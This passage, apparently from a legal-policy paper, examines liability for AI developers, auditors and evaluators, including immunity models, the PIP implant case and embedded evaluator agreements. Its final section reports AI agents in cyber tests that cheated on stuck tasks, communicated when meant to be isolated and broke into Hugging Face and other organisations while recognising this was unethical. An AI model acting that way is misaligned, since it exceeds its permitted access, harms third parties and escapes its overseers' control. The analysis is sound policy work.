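The earlier example of two AI developers shows what can go wrong when a modest safety standard brings immunity. The fear of damages makes the higher-risk developer spend $3.47 million on care, more than the compulsory floor of $2.16 million. If meeting the floor brings immunity, it cuts its spending to the floor, and its chance of an accident rises from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent. The cost to society from that developer becomes

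2.16 + 0.1 × 400/3.16 = 14.81

and the mean for the two developers rises from 8.87 to 10.07. That is worse than liability alone (9.06) or the best single standard alone (9.00).

A presumption can do the same damage if it makes lawsuits much harder to win. Suppose it halves the chance that victims recover, from 50 to 25 per cent. The higher-risk developer would then choose to spend

√(0.1 × 0.25 × 400) − 1 = 2.16

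which is exactly the floor, so the result is the same as full immunity. Even a reduction to 40 per cent would raise the mean cost to 9.16, more than under the single standard.

A shield can work if the standard is much higher. The higher-risk developer expects to pay 7.94 in care and damages under full liability, so it would spend 5.32 on care, the ideal amount for its level of risk, in return for immunity. The lower-risk developer expects to pay only 3.74 in care and damages if it stays liable under the floor, so it would rather do that than spend 5.32 for immunity.

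| Rule | Care, lower-risk developer | Care, higher-risk developer | Mean social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 2.16 with full liability | 2.16 | 3.47 | 8.87 |
| Floor of 2.16 with immunity | 2.16 | 2.16 | 10.07 |
| Compulsory standard of 4 with immunity | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| No floor, and immunity for those that choose to meet 5.32 | 1.24 | 5.32 | 8.68 |
| Floor of 2.16, and immunity only for those that choose to meet 5.32 | 2.16 | 5.32 | 8.49 |

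The last arrangement reaches the ideal because each developer chooses the standard that suits its risk. It resembles a June 2026 version of SB 813, which proposed a minimum standard and a stricter one but did not grant immunity for meeting either.

A real regulator would find this hard to copy because it would have to know how much the most dangerous developers ought to spend on care, and the auditor would have to measure care accurately. If a developer could pass by spending 2.16 on care while appearing to spend 5.32, the mean cost would go back to 10.07. Neither developer would choose to meet a standard above 7.94.

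Victims could also be worse off even when society gains. The demanding standard lowers the higher-risk developer's chance of an accident from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, but that developer's victims would no longer receive any compensation, so their expected uncompensated loss would rise from $4.47 million to $6.32 million.

### The case for protecting audited developers

Supporters of legal protection think it would persuade developers to accept more scrutiny than the law requires. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that government-authorised private bodies certify frontier developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, wants competing verifiers that can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. The California Senate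 Judiciary Committee pointed out that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers.

California now has the voluntary scheme but offers little legal reward for joining it. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. That may be true for products sold to hospitals and banks, which can insist on an audit. But buyers' trust gives a developer less reason to pay for an audit of dangers that fall mainly on people who don't buy its products.

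A government can also require companies to accept oversight instead of offering them an incentive to volunteer. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete for their business. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach for the largest developers. When participation is compulsory, immunity can't be justified as a reward for joining.

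The other main argument for legal protection is that it makes liability more predictable, and this applies to compulsory audits too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory supports this argument where a regulator has judged the particular product. A developer can't learn whether its model is safe enough from an audit that only checks paperwork, so passing one shouldn't give the same protection.

### The case against, and some narrower rewards

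An audit can quickly become out of date, because the developer may give the model new tools or learn of a new danger after the auditor has examined it. Liability accounts for these changes because a court considers what the company knew when it acted. Legal protection based on last year's audit removes the company's incentive to respond to them. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete, but only after someone noticed the problem.

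Developers could also look for a lenient auditor. King expects competition to improve verification, because developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. They may avoid strict ones for the same reason. Even honest auditors sometimes make mistakes, and a developer can take advantage of this. Suppose each auditor has a 10 per cent chance of passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that tries five auditors and shows the court only its best result has a

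1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

chance of getting at least one pass. Any law that gives legal weight to an audit should therefore make developers disclose every audit they commissioned, including those they stopped early. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a bad verifier's licence, which should discourage deliberate leniency but might come only after a disaster.

Compensation is harder to replace. The vaccine programme protected manufacturers but paid injured patients from a fund. Neither SB 3444 nor the first AI version of SB 813 offered victims anything in place of their lawsuits. The federal SAFETY Act of 2002, which covers anti-terrorism technology, is somewhat better. It limits what the seller of an approved product can owe after a terrorist attack, but the seller must carry insurance in an amount set by the government, so victims can recover at least up to that amount.

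Legislatures could reward companies for passing audits without taking compensation away from injured people. New Jersey and Oregon generally bar punitive damages over FDA-approved drugs, unless the manufacturer withheld information from the agency. A similar rule for AI would reduce the largest and least predictable awards while letting the chatbot patient recover his losses. It would somewhat weaken deterrence, especially where ordinary damages are already too low to deter, so the audit would have to be demanding.

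A presumption of care could also be reasonable if it covered only the model version and type of danger that the auditor had examined, and ended once the developer learned of a problem. The chatbot company could then rely on a good audit of its medical safeguards if neither it nor the auditor had found the failure. It would lose the presumption in the patient's case because its own researchers had already told it about the danger.

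## The liability of evaluators and auditors

An injured person may also want to sue the auditor that approved the developer's safety practices, particularly if the developer has gone bankrupt. American law makes this difficult, especially for people who lost money without being injured. In a long dispute over breast implants, European courts have had to decide how much a certifier should have noticed.

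### Financial losses

The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). In 1924 an accounting firm certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, was worth more than $1 million. Stern was in fact insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 of invented sales. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. A finance company called Ultramares saw one, lent Stern money and lost it when Stern collapsed.

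New York's highest court refused to let Ultramares recover for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, because a jury might find the audit so poor that the accountants couldn't have believed their own certificate.

Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had ruled against a firm that weighed beans for a seller and overstated the weight. The weighers knew who the buyer was and that he would pay according to their certificate. Most states now follow a rule that falls between these two decisions. An auditor that carelessly gives false information is liable for negligent misrepresentation to the limited group of people it knew would receive the report, if they relied on it in the kind of transaction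 the auditor had in mind. A hospital that bought an AI system after reading its audit could have such a claim.

The owner of the emptied bank account could not win a claim against the auditor, because she never saw an audit. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has a broader rule for people under a public duty to supply information, which might apply to the auditors that Illinois will require. But Illinois wrote its audit requirement to prevent catastrophes, so her claim would probably fail under that rule too.

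### Physical injuries

Courts are more willing to hold a safety tester liable when someone is hurt. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man. Underwriters' Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, had approved the extinguisher's design. The organisation had no contract with him, but a federal court in Delaware let his negligence claim against it go ahead.

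In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. The magazine told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A California appeal court held that the publisher could be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it had not taken reasonable care to check the shoes. The court rejected strict liability because the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes.

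Under the general rule that many states now follow, someone who carelessly performs a safety check for another party can be liable for a stranger's physical injury in three situations. The patient injured by the chatbot would have trouble with each:

- The careless check increased the danger. An audit that leaves a chatbot exactly as it was probably doesn't.
- The auditor took over a duty that the developer owed to the victim. An outside audit normally adds to the developer's own checks without replacing them.
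- The developer or the victim relied on the check. The patient never read the audit, and the company's own researchers had already found the danger, so it wasn't relying on the auditor to find it.

His case would be stronger if the company had cancelled its own medical tests because it expected the auditor to run them. It would also depend on what the auditor had agreed to examine. If an Illinois developer's framework didn't mention medical advice, the auditor could say that it had never undertaken to check it. Liability therefore gives auditors a reason to accept only narrow assignments.

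Non-profit status does not reliably protect an evaluator from liability. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a non-profit that inspected and accredited blood banks owed a duty of care to a patient who contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had resisted a screening test that might have caught the infected donation. The court found a duty partly because blood banks and regulators relied heavily on the association's standards. An AI evaluator with similar influence could face the same argument.

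### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world. For about a decade, it filled many of them with a cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. EU law required PIP to have a notified body assess its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to do this.

TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff used the warnings to hide evidence of the unapproved silicone. TÜV did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants themselves.

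French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. Several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. But PIP had collapsed, and its insurance covered only harm in France, so thousands of women turned to TÜV for compensation. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it too.

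A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017, the Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can sue them.

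Schmitt lost her case later that year because the German courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. In 2020, in a claim by a health insurer, the same German court held that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients. It sent the case back for more fact-finding.

French courts repeatedly disagreed with each other:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable to more than 1,600 women and several distributors |
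| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | TÜV did its job properly and is not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in a second case | TÜV must pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each for now, or €60 million in total |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation | The 2015 judgment can't stand, and another court must hear the appeal |
| May 2021 | Paris court of appeal | TÜV was negligent |

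The victims' lawyers argued that PIP's purchases showed it was using unapproved silicone, because it had bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. The Paris judgment came more than seven years after the first verdict, and disputes over compensation continued after that. Victims can eventually get money by suing a certifier when the manufacturer has none, but this is a slow and uncertain substitute for insurance.

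Under the Court of Justice's test, a certifier must investigate only after it sees evidence of a problem. This also gives it a reason not to look for any, much like a developer that avoids testing. The EU has since addressed this directly in its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to make surprise visits at least once every five years.

An AI auditor could be in TÜV's position if a developer hid its worst test results. Under a rule like the Court of Justice's, the auditor might escape liability if nothing looked wrong, but not if an employee had told it that the results existed.

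### What liability would change

Auditors paid by their clients have a reason to be lenient, and liability can counteract it. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract for three years if it reports a serious weakness. A lenient report is then worth $3 million to it. Suppose also that the weakness has a 2 per cent chance of causing $400 million of harm, and that a court would make a lenient auditor pay 40 per cent of this, or $160 million. The expected cost of leniency is

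2% × $160 million = $3.2 million

so an honest report is slightly better for the auditor. The result depends on how much the auditor can actually be made to pay.

| Legal rule | Most the auditor would pay | Expected cost of leniency | More than $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | No |
| Full liability, and the auditor can pay | $160 million | $3.2 million | Yes |
| Full liability, but the auditor has only $20 million | $20 million | $0.4 million | No |
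| Liability capped at $50 million | $50 million | $1 million | No |

Most AI evaluators probably resemble the third row more than the second, so liability alone won't make a small auditor strict about catastrophic risks. It would have more effect on a large accounting or consulting firm, which also has a reputation to protect in its other lines of business.

Liability also costs careful auditors money. Suppose a good audit leaves a 1 per cent chance of the same harm from some other flaw, and courts would wrongly blame the auditor in a tenth of these cases. That adds 1% × 10% × $160 million = $160,000 to the expected cost of each audit. A commercial firm can raise its fee, but a non-profit that audits for free would have to ask its donors for the money, and might stop auditing instead.

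Even large accounting firms can go bankrupt. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest in the United States, did so in 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits. Its failure removed whatever protection its assets had offered to people harmed by its audits.

An evaluator that fears liability could also continue working but write less. Every sentence in a report might help a claimant, so the evaluator's lawyers would prefer a short statement that the developer followed certain procedures, with many disclaimers. AI evaluators currently publish many details about their methods, doubts and disagreements with developers, and these details are often more useful to the public than a pass or fail.

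### Caps, insurance and protection for good-faith work

A cap keeps the largest claims from bankrupting an auditor, but it has to be high enough to affect the auditor's behavior. Germany caps what a company's financial auditor can owe the company. In 2021, it raised the cap for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. This followed the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose auditor had approved accounts containing €1.9 billion that apparently did not exist. In the example above, a cap would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh the value of the contract.

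In the United States, a 1995 federal law reduced accountants' exposure by making most defendants in securities cases responsible only for their own share of the loss unless they had knowingly broken the law. A similar rule would greatly benefit an AI auditor if the developer had gone bankrupt, because a court could otherwise sometimes make the auditor pay the developer's share too. However, the victims would then not recover the developer's share.

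Compulsory insurance helps victims because it gives them somebody who can pay. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless a government takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Most high-risk systems don't need a notified body, though, so the requirement protects relatively few people. Insurance preserves the auditor's incentive to be strict only if the insurer can recognise lenient work and charge more for it, which is hard in a new field with few past claims.

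Legislatures can also shield good-faith work from liability. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court held that an insurer could be liable for careless safety inspections after a construction hoist fell and killed several workers. Insurers warned that they would stop inspecting workplaces, and many states passed laws protecting them. The federal FRONTIER Act would give some immunity to the independent verification organisations (IVOs) it licenses. This would help small organisations take part, but it would remove the legal incentive to be strict just as audits became compulsory.

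Protecting evaluators from developers' lawsuits over honest but damaging reports makes it easier for them to be strict, while protecting them from lawsuits by injured people makes it easier for them to be lenient. Congress made a similar distinction for hospitals in 1986. It protected doctors from damages claims by colleagues they had criticised in formal reviews, provided they had made a reasonable effort to learn the facts, but it did not stop patients from suing.

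The best arrangement for AI would probably protect evaluators fully from retaliation by developers and cap what they owe victims for ordinary mistakes, with insurance up to the cap. A small non-profit could then do evaluations without the risk that one honest error would force it to close. The cap should not apply to an evaluator that knowingly hides a danger or approves tests it never checked.

### California's register of auditors

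California has started with a register of AI auditors under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Fox-Sowell reported that the law's standards cover transparency, integrity and independence. In August 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) described an earlier version that would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The state agency responsible expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the programme.

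The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed the bill. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment group, supported both it and SB 813. The two bills would have worked closely together. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), under the June 2026 version of SB 813 a new commission would have written procedures for suspending or removing auditors on grounds including misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping. The legislature later dropped that commission.

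Losing its registration could hurt an auditor more than a modest damages award would, and the state could revoke it before anyone is injured. But revocation would not compensate anyone, and a developer could still use an unregistered evaluator for work that California law doesn't cover.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

The best-known evaluators of frontier models work under agreements with the developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in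 agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories.

The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

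Despite the redactions, METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models in question had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Fewer important details were redacted in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access. Apart from a few exceptions that it noted, METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

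A British parliamentary committee has tried to see the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the material could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A court could be harder to refuse, because a judge can order disclosure while keeping the documents from competitors.

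### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors. Their access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

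Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two organizations' arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for every evaluator except Transluce.

| Assessor | Task | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
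| Transluce | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | Staff look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | Researchers analyse the inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

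Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it could delay a warning from an employee who knows about a real danger.

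Transluce isn't accepting payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will tell the public what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including results on internal-only models. If the report described a serious danger, OpenAI would find it hard to claim later in court that its board hadn't known.

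*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Security researchers often wait too, so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify if users are already getting hurt and could protect themselves by not using the product.

### Who would pay if an evaluator made a mistake

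The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to cover liability to outsiders. They don't specify whether the developer would indemnify the evaluator (pay any damages the evaluator owed) or whether the evaluator has insurance. An indemnity would protect a small non-profit evaluator from ruin, but it would also make the evaluator more dependent on the company it is assessing. If that company went bankrupt, the indemnity would be worth little.

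A claimant would also struggle to prove that an evaluator had been careless. Courts usually compare a professional's work with what others in the profession do, and AI evaluation has few settled practices. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no accepted methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Courts could eventually use standards like this to assess an evaluator's independence and access, but not to establish that its tests were good.

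Some critics doubt that current evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that such ties don't always stop an evaluator from criticising a company, but it doesn't show how often they soften a report.

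Making evaluators liable would not end the dependence on developers that worries Ramakrishnan, because a developer could still choose which evaluators to admit and what they see. He recommends outside experts with their own legal powers, who would not need the developer's permission. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

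## Harm caused during testing, before release

A safety test can directly harm people. To find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers usually give it a practice target and turn off the safeguards that would stop it from attacking. If the model can reach the internet, it may attack a real target instead. In 2026, four frontier developers disclosed that this had happened in their tests.

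### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It did not yet know whose AI system it was.

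Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they entered Hugging Face's systems.

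The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research; both are AI safety organisations. The three investigated at OpenAI over six days, unpaid. They found that about 1,200 agents were communicating when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

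OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators said they had noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The report's scope is a bigger limitation for a court, because the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier warning signs in training or how OpenAI responded. The report is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care, though it is good evidence of what the agents did.

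Accounts of how OpenAI found out also conflict. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, the agents had been inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI knew.

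### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

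In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts, it described all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and said that it had notified everyone affected. Irregular, an outside partner, had built all the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

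Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude seemed to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A victim who settled in August based on the July explanation might have asked for too little.

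Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Who has sued

No developer appears to have paid any of these victims, and no victim is known to have sued. Hugging Face is the obvious claimant. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot reported that he asked OpenAI to share records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million in computing power to research on cybersecurity tools. These measures would help the industry more than they would compensate Hugging Face.

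On 29 September, a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, but not damages. LASST owns none of the affected computers, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and has to show an injury of its own. According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), LASST claims as its injury the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

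California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. Stanciuc reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint lists other affected organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

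Bonta does not have to prove what Hugging Face lost, but he may struggle to show that a break-in at a private company interfered with a public right. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could find many more violations if it counted each misleading statement separately. Hugging Face would have no claim to the fines.

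The plaintiffs in these suits mainly ask judges to control OpenAI's future conduct. Florida's attorney general has similarly asked for a temporary order against developing models without independent oversight. If any of these requests succeeds, a judge rather than a regulator will have set a safety rule for testing through a lawsuit about past harm.

### Why negligence fits better than product liability

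OpenAI had not distributed the internal model, so a court would probably reject a product liability claim over it. The result should usually be the same for a model that also has paying customers, because the copy that did the damage was running in the developer's own test. The EU's new directive is slightly broader, since it covers products a company has put into service without selling them. A court might decide that an internal test counts as putting a model into service, but Hugging Face still could not claim under the directive, because it is a business.

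A negligence claim doesn't have this problem. It is also simpler in one respect than the claims over the Florida State University shooting, because no criminal came between the model and the victims. The developer started the agents itself, and California law prevents it from blaming the harm on their autonomy. The obstacles that protect an auditor from strangers' claims also matter less, because a tester that sets a hacking model loose has created the danger rather than just failed to notice it.

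OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar noted that security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations continued each time. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. That is a poor defence to negligence because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

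Delangue told Fortune (2026) that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". If other developers constantly monitored their tests, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI. Even if none did, a court could find the whole industry careless under *The T.J. Hooper*.

The test's design may also have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop would probably have taken little effort.

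Anthropic's published reports could help both sides. Earlier reports on its models described milder forms of the same behaviour, which makes the danger easier to foresee, but its tests before release had not shown that the behaviour could be this severe. The company admits that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Leaving the usual safeguards on would have been a worse precaution, because the test was meant to measure what the model could do without them.

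### Paying for an investigation

Hugging Face's known losses are largely the cost of investigating what happened and securing its systems again. Like the bank-account holder's loss, these costs are mostly financial, which makes them hard to recover in negligence. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost because of a huge gas leak nearby, since the gas had not damaged their property. A company has a better case than those businesses if an intruder altered its servers, but courts disagree about whether corrupted software or data counts as damaged property.

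Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's belongings, has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff, and Intel spent time and money trying to block them. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could argue that agents running commands on its servers did impair them. The companies that hadn't noticed Claude would find impairment much harder to prove.

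Computer-crime statutes treat these costs more generously. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to an intrusion. California's equivalent, on which LASST relies, covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But these laws address deliberate break-ins, so a victim must show that the developer acted knowingly or intentionally. The federal Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

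| Claim | What the victim must prove | Does it cover investigation costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless | Doubtful without damage to property |
| Trespass to chattels | Intentional interference that damaged or impaired the computers | Not on their own |
| Computer-crime statutes | Knowing or intentional access without permission | Yes |

A developer that was careless but did not know what its agents were doing may therefore owe nothing for the most likely kind of loss. LASST tries to get around this by alleging that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. The May and July warnings support that argument, but staff could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face. Courts are also more reluctant to infer a company's guilty intent by combining what different employees knew than to find the company careless.

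The gap weakens deterrence too. Suppose that checking a test's internet connection costs $50,000 and removes a 2 per cent chance of a $5 million loss. The check prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if $4.5 million of the loss is investigation costs that no victim can recover, the developer expects to save only

2% × $500,000 = $10,000

and has little financial reason to pay for the check. Ramakrishnan's proposal to extend the duty of care to economic injury would solve this problem for hacking.

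### Dividing the blame

Anthropic says that a misunderstanding between it and Irregular left the internet connection open without either of them knowing. Both could have checked whether it was open. Anthropic is making repairs as if it were responsible, but it is doing so to improve its procedures, and this does not settle who would owe damages.

Suppose a victim suffers $1 million in economic loss, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the developer and 40 per cent on the company that built the test. In California, the victim could collect the full $1 million from either company. The developer would probably pay it and then seek $400,000 from the test builder. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the victim would not recover the $400,000 if the test builder couldn't pay. A contract between the two companies can change how they split the cost.

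Hiring an expert to do the testing doesn't always free a developer from liability. American courts often hold a company liable for a contractor's negligence when the work is especially dangerous without special precautions. Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off seems to fit that description.

The tester would deserve more of the blame if it had chosen the risk deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic might still share the fault, because it had supplied a version without cyber safeguards. It has since set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models in this way. A court could later use those conditions as a measure of reasonable care.

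### Strict liability for dangerous tests

Victims would not have to prove carelessness if courts treated these tests as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives. Under the most recent *Restatement of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Courts have applied this rule to tests before. In *Berg v. Reaction Motors* (1962), New Jersey's Supreme Court held a company strictly liable for damage that its rocket-engine tests had done to nearby houses. Frontier AI tests resemble rocket tests in that few companies run them and the people at risk have no say. During testing, the developer is still running the model, so the usual objection, that a manufacturer no longer controls a dangerous object after selling it, doesn't apply.

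The argument for strict liability is strongest if care can't remove the risk. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers think better security alone won't prevent more incidents. If that is right, some people harmed by careful developers would get no compensation under negligence. Strict liability would also make developers consider whether a dangerous test is worth running, a decision that courts applying negligence seldom examine.

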